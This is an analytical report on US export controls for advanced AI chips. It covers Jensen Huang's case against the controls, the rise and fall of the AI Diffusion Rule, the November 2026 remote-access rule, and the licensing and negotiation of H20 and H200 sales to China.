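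Nobody can measure how much a ban speeds up Chinese chip production, because there is no way to observe what China would have produced without controls. The limits on chipmaking machines suggest the effect is fairly small for now. It would be larger if Chinese firms learned to make the machines themselves or bought more of them from allied countries. One could therefore accept Huang's argument about chips and conclude that the US should tighten its controls on machines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that those controls were crucial to keeping America's lead, The Korea Times reports.

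People also disagree about which years matter. Patel argued that the next few are critical because AI models are becoming able to find security holes in important software. The American company Anthropic built the first such model, Mythos, and held it back so that others could repair their software. Patel said that a Chinese developer with more chips might have built one first. Huang replied that the US should stay ahead by having far more computing power, and that governments and researchers should talk to China about misuse. He was more worried about permanently losing the world's second-largest technology market. The top rows of the table, where sales help China, matter most to anyone who expects AI's most dangerous advances within two or three years, while Huang's argument depends on the bottom rows.

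### Whether sales keep developers on Nvidia's software

Huang is right that software such as CUDA makes developers reluctant to switch chips. He gave Patel the examples of x86 and Arm, the processor families used in most personal computers and phones, which competitors have found very hard to displace.

But large AI developers already switch between chips. As Patel pointed out, Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. He also noted that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, but Chinese competitors still emerged. Huang answered that chips differ from cars because a driver can switch brands in a day.

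AI may be making it easier to switch chips. One developer described to JPMorgan a move to AMD's chips that took three days. If such moves become normal, Nvidia's hold on Chinese developers will be weak. Huang would also have less reason to fear a Chinese standard, because developers elsewhere could easily move a Chinese model from Huawei's chips to Nvidia's.

The Chinese government also knows that Nvidia's software could make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's strategy to that of a drug dealer who wants to "hook" a customer, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts the strategy can work on a country so determined to build its own chips. In December 2025 McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, but Beijing later restricted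 the H200 too. This suggests that Beijing cares more about independence than he had assumed, which also makes Huang's strategy less likely to work.

Rented chips are the best evidence that dependence can be useful to the US. Tencent and others had come to rely on Nvidia hardware abroad, so Washington could disrupt their plans with a single rule in November 2026. Miller writes that some analysts had foreseen this advantage, though the Trump administration did little to develop it. The drawback was that Chinese developers had been able to train models on those chips in the meantime.

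### Nvidia's growth without China

In December 2025, Huang dismissed the idea that Nvidia could make up for China by growing elsewhere, saying, "You're not going to replace China." Yet Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year with almost no sales in China. The company would have earned more with those sales, but it clearly has not lacked money for research.

Nvidia can also make only a limited number of chips. McGuire wrote that it could barely keep up with American demand, so some of the chips it sold to China would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Those buyers wouldn't replace every lost H200 sale, because the H200 is an older design that some customers no longer want. Losing China would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere fell, which could happen because a few very large customers account for much of the spending on AI chips.

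In the interview with Patel, Huang asked him to admit that any additional sale benefits the American technology industry. It probably does, through profits, taxes and some jobs. But that benefit has to be weighed against the computing power China gains, and Huang was oddly relaxed about that. "And of course we’re going to send them compute," he said. "So what?"

### The comparison with 5G

Huang often compares AI chips to 5G mobile networks. He says that US policy isolated Huawei in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself, and that it grew large there before selling its equipment to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Huang fears that countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia will adopt Huawei's AI chips in the same way, particularly if popular open models from China run best on them.

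The history doesn't fit the argument very well. Huawei was already the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment before the US began to restrict its supplies in 2019. It could also make enough of that equipment for customers at home and abroad, whereas its AI chips are scarce even in China. Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei was now exporting its technology to the rest of the world, but each AI chip it exports leaves one fewer for customers in China.

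In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. He calculated that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the US planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei would make in China that year. American cloud companies were also spending seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors. He thinks selling H200s to China could bring about the outcome Huang fears, because Chinese cloud companies with plenty of these chips could build data centres abroad.

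Huang's best reply is that manufacturing matters less than people think. He told Patel that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were 50 times better than the previous Hopper generation, though the transistors had improved by only about 75 per cent. The rest of the gain came from better design, networking and software. The figure of 50 is Nvidia's own and won't apply to every task, but the general point is sound, and Huawei can use the same methods. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and rivals Nvidia's 72-chip system on some measures, according to an analyst interviewed by The Straits Times. But it costs $8 million and uses more than five times as many chips, which is a serious drawback because Huawei can't make enough of them.

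Some critics don't think the choice of chip matters much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, objects that Huang treats a Chinese model as good news if it runs on Nvidia's hardware and bad news if it runs on someone else's. For a government worried about cyberattacks, the model's abilities and its owner's intentions matter more than the chip. Huang conceded to Patel that it would be bad if China were first to build a model like Mythos, even on Nvidia's chips.

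### Huang's interest in the argument

Nvidia would make a lot of money if Washington and Beijing both accepted Huang's argument. The Los Angeles Times reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 because he didn't consider him "an objective, credible source". According to Miller, Nvidia also prefers to have many AI developers, including Chinese ones, because if a few American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic came to dominate AI, they could bargain hard over chip prices.

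These interests are a good reason to check what Huang says, but they don't make it false. He would have the same motive to say that controls help Huawei if it were true. His critics aren't neutral either. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. That gives him a professional stake in the success of the controls.

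Huang's interest shows more in how he handles the evidence. In April 2026 he told Patel that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better, and a month later he said China had all the chips it needed. When Patel asked how Nvidia could win in China on quality if China would do just as well without it, Huang answered that people who can't get the better product take what is left. That fairly describes a buyer under a ban, but it also means the ban leaves China with worse chips.

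## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

Huang's case against export controls is mostly about China, but Nvidia also fought the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered nearly every other country. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The Trump administration dropped it four months later and replaced it in November 2026 with controls on a few countries and on rented computing power.

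### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence by default for sales of advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

- Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying for use in those countries without a licence. They had to certify that they wouldn't pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.
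- China, Russia and about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, along with Macau, stayed under the existing near-ban.
- All other countries faced a cap. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. They included India, Israel, Switzerland and some members of the European Union, such as Poland.

BIS measured the cap by adding up the performance scores of all the chips a country bought, using the same score that decides whether a chip needs a licence. Each capped country could buy chips worth 790 million points from 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached that figure and refuse them afterwards. A government could get up to double the cap if it promised to protect the chips to American standards.

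Small orders didn't need a licence. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million points a year, as long as the chips came directly from the exporter and not through a distributor.

Companies that ran data centres could get much more computing power by applying for trusted status. A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for "universal" status, which let it build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its computing power in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the US. "National" status was also open to companies from capped countries. It gave each company a separate allowance in each country, rising from 633 million points in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027.

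BIS said it set the national allowances by estimating how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then choosing a limit about 12 months, or one generation, behind. The country cap of 790 million seems to come from a round number of Nvidia chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equals about 50,000 H100s. The other limits also convert to round numbers of H100s, with 1,700 for small orders and 40,000 rising to 320,000 for national operators.

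Operators that wanted trusted status had to follow BIS's security guidelines and disclose their dealings with the governments and armed forces of embargoed countries. If the owner of the chips couldn't vouch for the whole data centre, it had to name the other companies involved. BIS also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though allied buyers were largely exempt. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and some security conditions had a deadline of January 2026.

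### What Malaysia could have bought

Malaysia, which has many data centres serving foreign customers, was in the capped group. It could have bought chips in several ways at once, because BIS counted only licensed sales against the cap.

| Route | Limit, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year for each buyer |
| Licences under the national cap | 50,000 for 2025–2027 |
| Licences after a government agreement | up to 100,000 for 2025–2027 |
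| Each operator with national status | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Each operator with universal status | 7 per cent of its own worldwide total |

With a government agreement and one approved national operator, Malaysia could have had 420,000 H100s by 2027, about twice as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. Without either, it would have been limited to 50,000, plus small orders and whatever American or allied cloud companies built there. Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000 points, so a cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

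Few of the 120 countries were likely to want 50,000 H100s. The cap mattered most to governments with large plans for their own AI infrastructure, and it gave them a strong reason to accept American security conditions or rent from American cloud companies. Nvidia had reason to dislike this even if it sold the same number of chips, because the big cloud companies can bargain over prices and some design competing chips.

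### The Biden administration's reasons

BIS argued that controlling sales to China alone could not stop smuggling. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. A worldwide licence would let officials see who was buying and where the chips were going. A later investigation gave this worry some support. US authorities have been criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, since 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

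BIS also tried to limit remote access through the certificates that allied buyers had to sign. It wanted the largest clusters in places with a low risk of theft or misuse, because model weights are easy to copy. Customers in capped countries could still use American models over the internet. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would protect the technology while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

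### Nvidia's campaign and the other objectors

Nvidia began campaigning against the rule before BIS published it. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, said in a statement that it made "no sense" to control ordinary data-centre computers and technology already in gaming PCs. He asked Biden not to pre-empt Trump, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*.

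On 13 January Finkle attacked the rule at greater length on Nvidia's website. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* reports that he called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and accused the administration of trying to rig the market. He also praised Trump's first term as proof that America wins by competing and sharing its technology. The praise was clearly meant for the incoming president, who would be in office long before exporters had to comply.

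Finkle's complaint about gaming PCs was weak, because the published rule let companies sell gaming chips to capped countries without a licence. His complaint about the process was stronger. BIS made the rule effective immediately and set the deadline for public comments on 15 May, the day exporters had to start complying.

Nvidia then took its case to the new administration. Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January, and the company registered its own lobbyists that spring.

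Many others objected too. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, which rents out AI chips in many countries, called the rule "extreme regulatory overreach", according to PC Gamer. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed the rule out without proper consultation. Microsoft supported the security requirements but asked the Trump administration to remove the caps. The European Commission objected to restrictions on some EU members, and Poland and Switzerland complained about their own treatment. The rule's defenders were mainly Biden officials and national security specialists, though the AI developer Anthropic also supported it.

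### The withdrawal in May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce deals, including large AI chip sales that the caps would have made harder.

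BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The same day, BIS issued guidance warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules, and that letting Chinese developers train models on American chips could have legal consequences. The guidance also listed signs that a customer might be diverting chips.

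The replacement took eighteen months, during which the old text stayed in the regulations. Exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, a requirement dating from 2023. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that they did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

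The rules on renting computing power were even less clear. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had once advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. On that understanding, companies built data centres in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers.

### How much of the withdrawal was Nvidia's doing

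The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, as Nvidia wanted, but it would probably have done so without Nvidia's campaign. Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the long compliance period let him drop this rule before it affected anyone. Large American companies and friendly governments were also asking him to change it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the withdrawal as coming amid protests from industry, partners and allies, and attributes no special role to Nvidia.

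The same administration imposed the H20 licence requirement in April 2025 against Nvidia's wishes, which also suggests that the company had limited power that spring. The cases differ, since China is a rival and most of the countries the Diffusion Rule capped are partners. Still, Nvidia got its way on the rule, which many others also wanted withdrawn, but not on the H20, where its request conflicted with the government's policy on China.

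Nvidia may have had more influence over what came next. BIS stopped enforcing the entire rule, which was closer to Nvidia's position than to Microsoft's advice to remove the caps but keep the security conditions. That left rented chips largely unregulated until late 2026. But no public evidence connects the reported contacts between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to the delay, and the administration also had a trade truce with China to protect.

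### The rules of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced two main controls on where chips go and who uses them.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

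The remote-access control applies to data centres worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

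The control also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. Sellers must check who a data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a refusal to provide this information is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

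| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Worldwide licence requirement, with exemptions for 18 allies | Earlier controls, plus at least five more countries |
| Quantity | Caps for about 120 countries | No national caps; BIS reviews each application |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Allied buyers promised not to rent out enough to train a frontier model | Licence needed above about 750 H100s, anywhere |
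| American cloud companies abroad | Limits on the share of computing power outside the US and allied countries | Exempt from the five-country requirement if they report |
| Model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | No control |

The new rule affects fewer countries but is stricter about renting. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule treated a model as frontier. BIS therefore now requires a licence for far less computing power than a developer would need to train such a model in a reasonable time.

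BIS's power to do this is less certain. The agency says its 2023 controls already prohibited such rentals, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that position as a surprise to the companies involved. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A company challenging the rule in court could use that support against the agency.

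The rule came out days after Huang resigned as chief executive over his relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of working for China. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content, since lawyers had expected many of the changes. In an unusual statement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

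Nvidia's contacts at Commerce evidently helped it little once other departments took charge. But Trump still supported some chip exports. On the day the administration released the rule, he said that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Companies can still press for changes, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider contesting the 12-million-point limit and how BIS counts linked data centres.

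## The H20 and H200 licences for China

The November 2026 rule mainly concerns chips outside China. The Trump administration had already changed its policy on direct sales to Chinese buyers several times. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, promised in July to allow them again, and approved the much more powerful H200 in December. Huang had met Trump shortly before each decision, including the April one, which went against him.

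### The H20 ban of April 2025

Pressure to control the H20 grew after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025 and renewed worries about what China could do with Nvidia's chips. In early April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. On 9 April Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that the administration had held back its planned restrictions after the dinner. BIS was also short of staff, and its most senior expert on export controls had left that winter.

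The reprieve, if there was one, was brief. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April that the H20 would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had already ordered. The actual charge was about $4.5 billion because the company reused some materials. It lost more than that in sales. Sternlicht (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* that Huang attacked the rule in May and praised Trump's "bold vision" minutes later.

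### The reversal and the 15 per cent share

In July Huang met Trump in the Oval Office, and within days the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Officials linked the change to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, while insiders credited Huang (Mukherjee, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had imposed the ban, now called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. He said on television that the US should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology (Fortune, 2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, still supported the April ban and told Axios (2025) that it had been "critical".

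Huang returned to the White House on 6 August. BIS began issuing licences that week, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down.

The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids charging for export licence applications, as Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* explains. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the committee he had objected. The 15 per cent share would have raised little anyway. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s worldwide in the quarter to October 2025, so the share would have been at most about $7.5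 million.

### The H200 approval and its conditions

Huang wanted permission to sell China chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reports that Trump planned to raise the request with Chinese president Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea that autumn, but his advisers talked him out of it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was among those who warned of a national security risk, according to The Decoder.

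Trump then settled on an older chip, the H200. On 8 December, five days after another meeting with Huang, he announced that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25 per cent cut (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026, under which it would judge each licence application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse.

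The rule covers chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers
- shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the US for use there
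- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers
- an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips.

The second condition quantifies the first. Nvidia could ship China one chip for every two it shipped in the United States, so exporting a million chips would require two million American sales. This protects American buyers proportionally, but the limit on exports to China also rises with American demand.

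The 25 per cent charge on the H200 is a tariff, though people often call it a revenue share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips have to enter the US for testing before they go to China. Trump's proclamation puts a 25 per cent import tariff on advanced chips intended for customers outside the US, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. The government therefore collects its money when the chips enter the US, which avoids an obvious tax on exports.

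Meeks calls this a workaround. According to his account of Teter's testimony, quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Trump personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang, and officials devised the tariff after Teter warned that Nvidia couldn't legally just hand over its profits. Meeks also says Trump first asked for 50 per cent, which Tom's Hardware reports as half of the profits and The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* reports as half of the revenue. At Nvidia's usual margin, half of gross profit would be about 37 per cent of revenue.

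Meeks also claims that the administration wrote the rule for Nvidia and then presented it as a rule for the whole industry. The thresholds don't quite fit that claim. The limit of 21,000 is far above the H200's score of about 15,800 but just above the roughly 20,900 of AMD's MI325X. Whoever chose the limit evidently had AMD's chip in mind as well, even if Nvidia did most of the negotiating.

### What each step conceded

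The table compares the two chips with the B300, the best Nvidia chip on sale when Trump approved the H200. The last two columns are calculated from the specifications. One shows how long 10,000 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. The other shows how many times per second one chip can read through a 70-gigabyte model, which limits how fast it can produce text for a single user.

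| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Training time | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | over 5 years | 57 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | about 10 months | 69 |
| B300 | about 2,250 | 8.0 | about 4 months | 114 |

In July 2025, the administration allowed China to buy the H20, which has half the B300's memory speed but only about 7 per cent of its computing performance. The H200 reads memory only a fifth faster than the H20 but calculates nearly seven times as fast, so the December decision to allow it mainly gave Chinese developers a better chip for training models. The B300's lead over the H200 can be larger than the table shows, because the B300 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which many developers use to run finished models.

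Delays in selling the H200 to China made the concession smaller. The chip was one generation behind in December 2025 and two behind by August 2026, when Nvidia began shipping Rubin. Nvidia had not yet sold many H200s to China by then. The H200 is still useful in large numbers, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so a better chance of developing frontier models.

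### How Nvidia bargained over the conditions

The January rule set which chips could get a licence, but many of the terms are in the individual licences. An exporter applies to ship chips to a named buyer, and BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials draft conditions and show them to the exporter, who can object before the departments sign off. The buyer has to meet many of the conditions, so the exporter also needs to know what the buyer will accept.

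In one such negotiation, on a call in January 2026, Teter discussed the draft H200 conditions with more than a dozen officials and objected to three of the conditions. Semafor described the negotiation in November 2026, and a co-author reprinted the opening of the report in Obsolete's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*.

The draft required chip sellers to know, before shipping, who a buyer's cloud customers were. Teter called this a "poison pill". A company such as Alibaba rents computing power to a changing set of customers, and it might well refuse to give an American supplier their names. But if nobody checks these customers, a Chinese military laboratory could rent H200s from an approved buyer without applying for a licence.

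Officials also wanted sellers to vet any buyer of more than a few thousand chips, while Nvidia asked for a threshold in the tens of thousands. Several big Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Orders of that size would have triggered vetting under the draft but could have avoided it under Nvidia's proposal. As the table shows, 10,000 H200s are enough to train a frontier model in less than a year.

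Nvidia's third request was to limit the conditions on chips at the end of their life to those still under export control.

Teter then told the officials, "I was with the president when he and Jensen discussed this," and added, "He wants this to go fast." The people on the call fell silent. According to a longer summary of Semafor's report that Freedom Bunker reposted, Teter scolded officials in another exchange for failing to carry out Trump's agenda.

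Semafor's sources are anonymous, and Nvidia declined to comment. BIS didn't dispute the account of the call. Its spokesperson called such work with companies "completely routine", said that conditions often change in response to commercial concerns, and noted that four departments review the final version.

Even if Trump did want speed, a security review was still holding up sales in early February, almost two months after his announcement, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (2026). Chinese customers were waiting to see the terms before they ordered. Freifeld reported in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (2026) that the government was ready to license sales to TikTok's owner, but that Nvidia had not accepted the customer checks. According to Capacity, Nvidia replied that it was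 only an intermediary and couldn't accept or reject conditions by itself.

Teter described that role to Congress in December 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), BIS chief Jeff Kessler sent him the proposed conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented it to officials on a call, possibly the one Semafor describes.

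The committee's Republicans wrote the summary, and their heading for this part claims that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, which overstates the evidence. The Pentagon does list Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as military-backed, but Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their edits. The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with licence applicants, and that the result was "lengthy and robust".

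The department is right about the general practice, and an exporter has good reason to refuse terms that its customer can't meet. But these conditions were meant to prevent misuse by the same companies that were editing them. Kessler let Nvidia, which stood to earn billions from the sales, speak for those companies. Without the final licences, outsiders can't tell how many of the objections succeeded.

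### China's refusal of the chips

The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, Khaleej Times reports. That is more AI chips than Huawei made in 2025. But Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China when Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump in mid-May, according to Semafor.

Beijing had begun preparing limits almost as soon as Trump announced the sales. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials from two Chinese ministries called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and for what. The officials considered letting companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, which would give developers some of the computing power they lacked while preserving orders for Huawei and its domestic rivals.

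Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Even at $20,000 each, they would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

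On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

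China's refusal probably explains most of the halt, since US approval for the chips was still in place. But Nvidia also had political reasons to stop, and giving up about 2 per cent of its revenue was a cheap way to show Congress that it had changed. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had just issued its rule on remote access. On the day of the announcement, the board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to handle those issues "very carefully", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

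### Why Trump changed course

Many accounts credit Huang with the licences. Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance* reports that Trump approved several chip deals at Huang's urging and frequently overruled officials who had concerns about him. The timing of the July and December decisions, which both came within days of a meeting with Huang, is weak evidence of his influence. He was "in the building constantly", as a Republican operative put it in Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump*, so almost any decision would have followed a meeting with him. His access also did not always bring a favourable decision, as the April ban came days after the Mar-a-Lago dinner and months of lobbying failed to get Blackwell approved.

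Trade talks explain the H20 reversal at least as well. The US needed Chinese magnets, the administration itself linked them to the reversal, and Fortune judged that Chinese pressure had probably played a part. But Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chips, which weakens this explanation. Chinese negotiators may still have wanted the restriction lifted, either to set a precedent for stronger chips or to let China decide for itself how many to import. Trump announced the H200 sales about six weeks after meeting Xi. Reuters describes the licensing arrangement as one that Washington and Beijing negotiated, so diplomacy probably mattered there too.

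Some officials, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, already favoured sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't want "the standard to become Chinese". Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Trump thought the H200 carried less risk because Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. That reasoning doesn't account for how few of those systems Huawei could make. Huang may also have influenced Trump's view, since he had been warning officials about Huawei for months. Lutnick's department went from banning the H20 to defending its sale in three months, which suggests that its officials were following the president's decision more than leading it.

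The administration also had fewer people left to object. The Wire China (2025) reports that the administration had gutted the National Security Council, that specialists had left the Commerce Department, and that export controls there had taken second place to trade talks. This made it easier for both Huang and the trade negotiators to get their way.

The government's share of the sales is the weakest explanation. Trump demanded it for the H20 only after he had agreed to the sales, so it can't have caused the July reversal. It may have made the H200 decision more attractive to him, particularly if he bargained over the percentage himself. But a 25 per cent tariff on all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would have raised only $600 million, which is tiny relative to the federal budget.

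Trump might well have released the H20 without Huang's influence, because he had a trade deal to complete and the chip was weak. His decision to release the H200 is harder to explain without it. Senior advisers had just blocked Blackwell, and Trump could have refused to allow anything stronger than the H20. Instead he chose a chip nearly seven times as powerful, after Huang had spent months asking for an even stronger one.

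## Promises to manufacture in the United States

Nvidia also promised US factories that Trump could announce. On 14 April 2025, it said it planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years, with five manufacturing partners. The partners have since built a lot, but the $500 billion total is hard to check, and there is little evidence that the promise won Nvidia policies that other chip companies didn't also get.

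### How a factory pledge can buy policy

A politician can benefit from a factory pledge as soon as a company makes it, while the company pays later, during construction, and can leave much of the cost to the suppliers who own the factories. The headline totals cover several years and often include work the company would have done anyway. They are tedious to check, and the politician who welcomed the pledge has little reason to do so, because a shortfall would embarrass him too. In return for the pledge, the company may get tariff relief, faster permits or a better hearing on an unrelated matter such as export licences.

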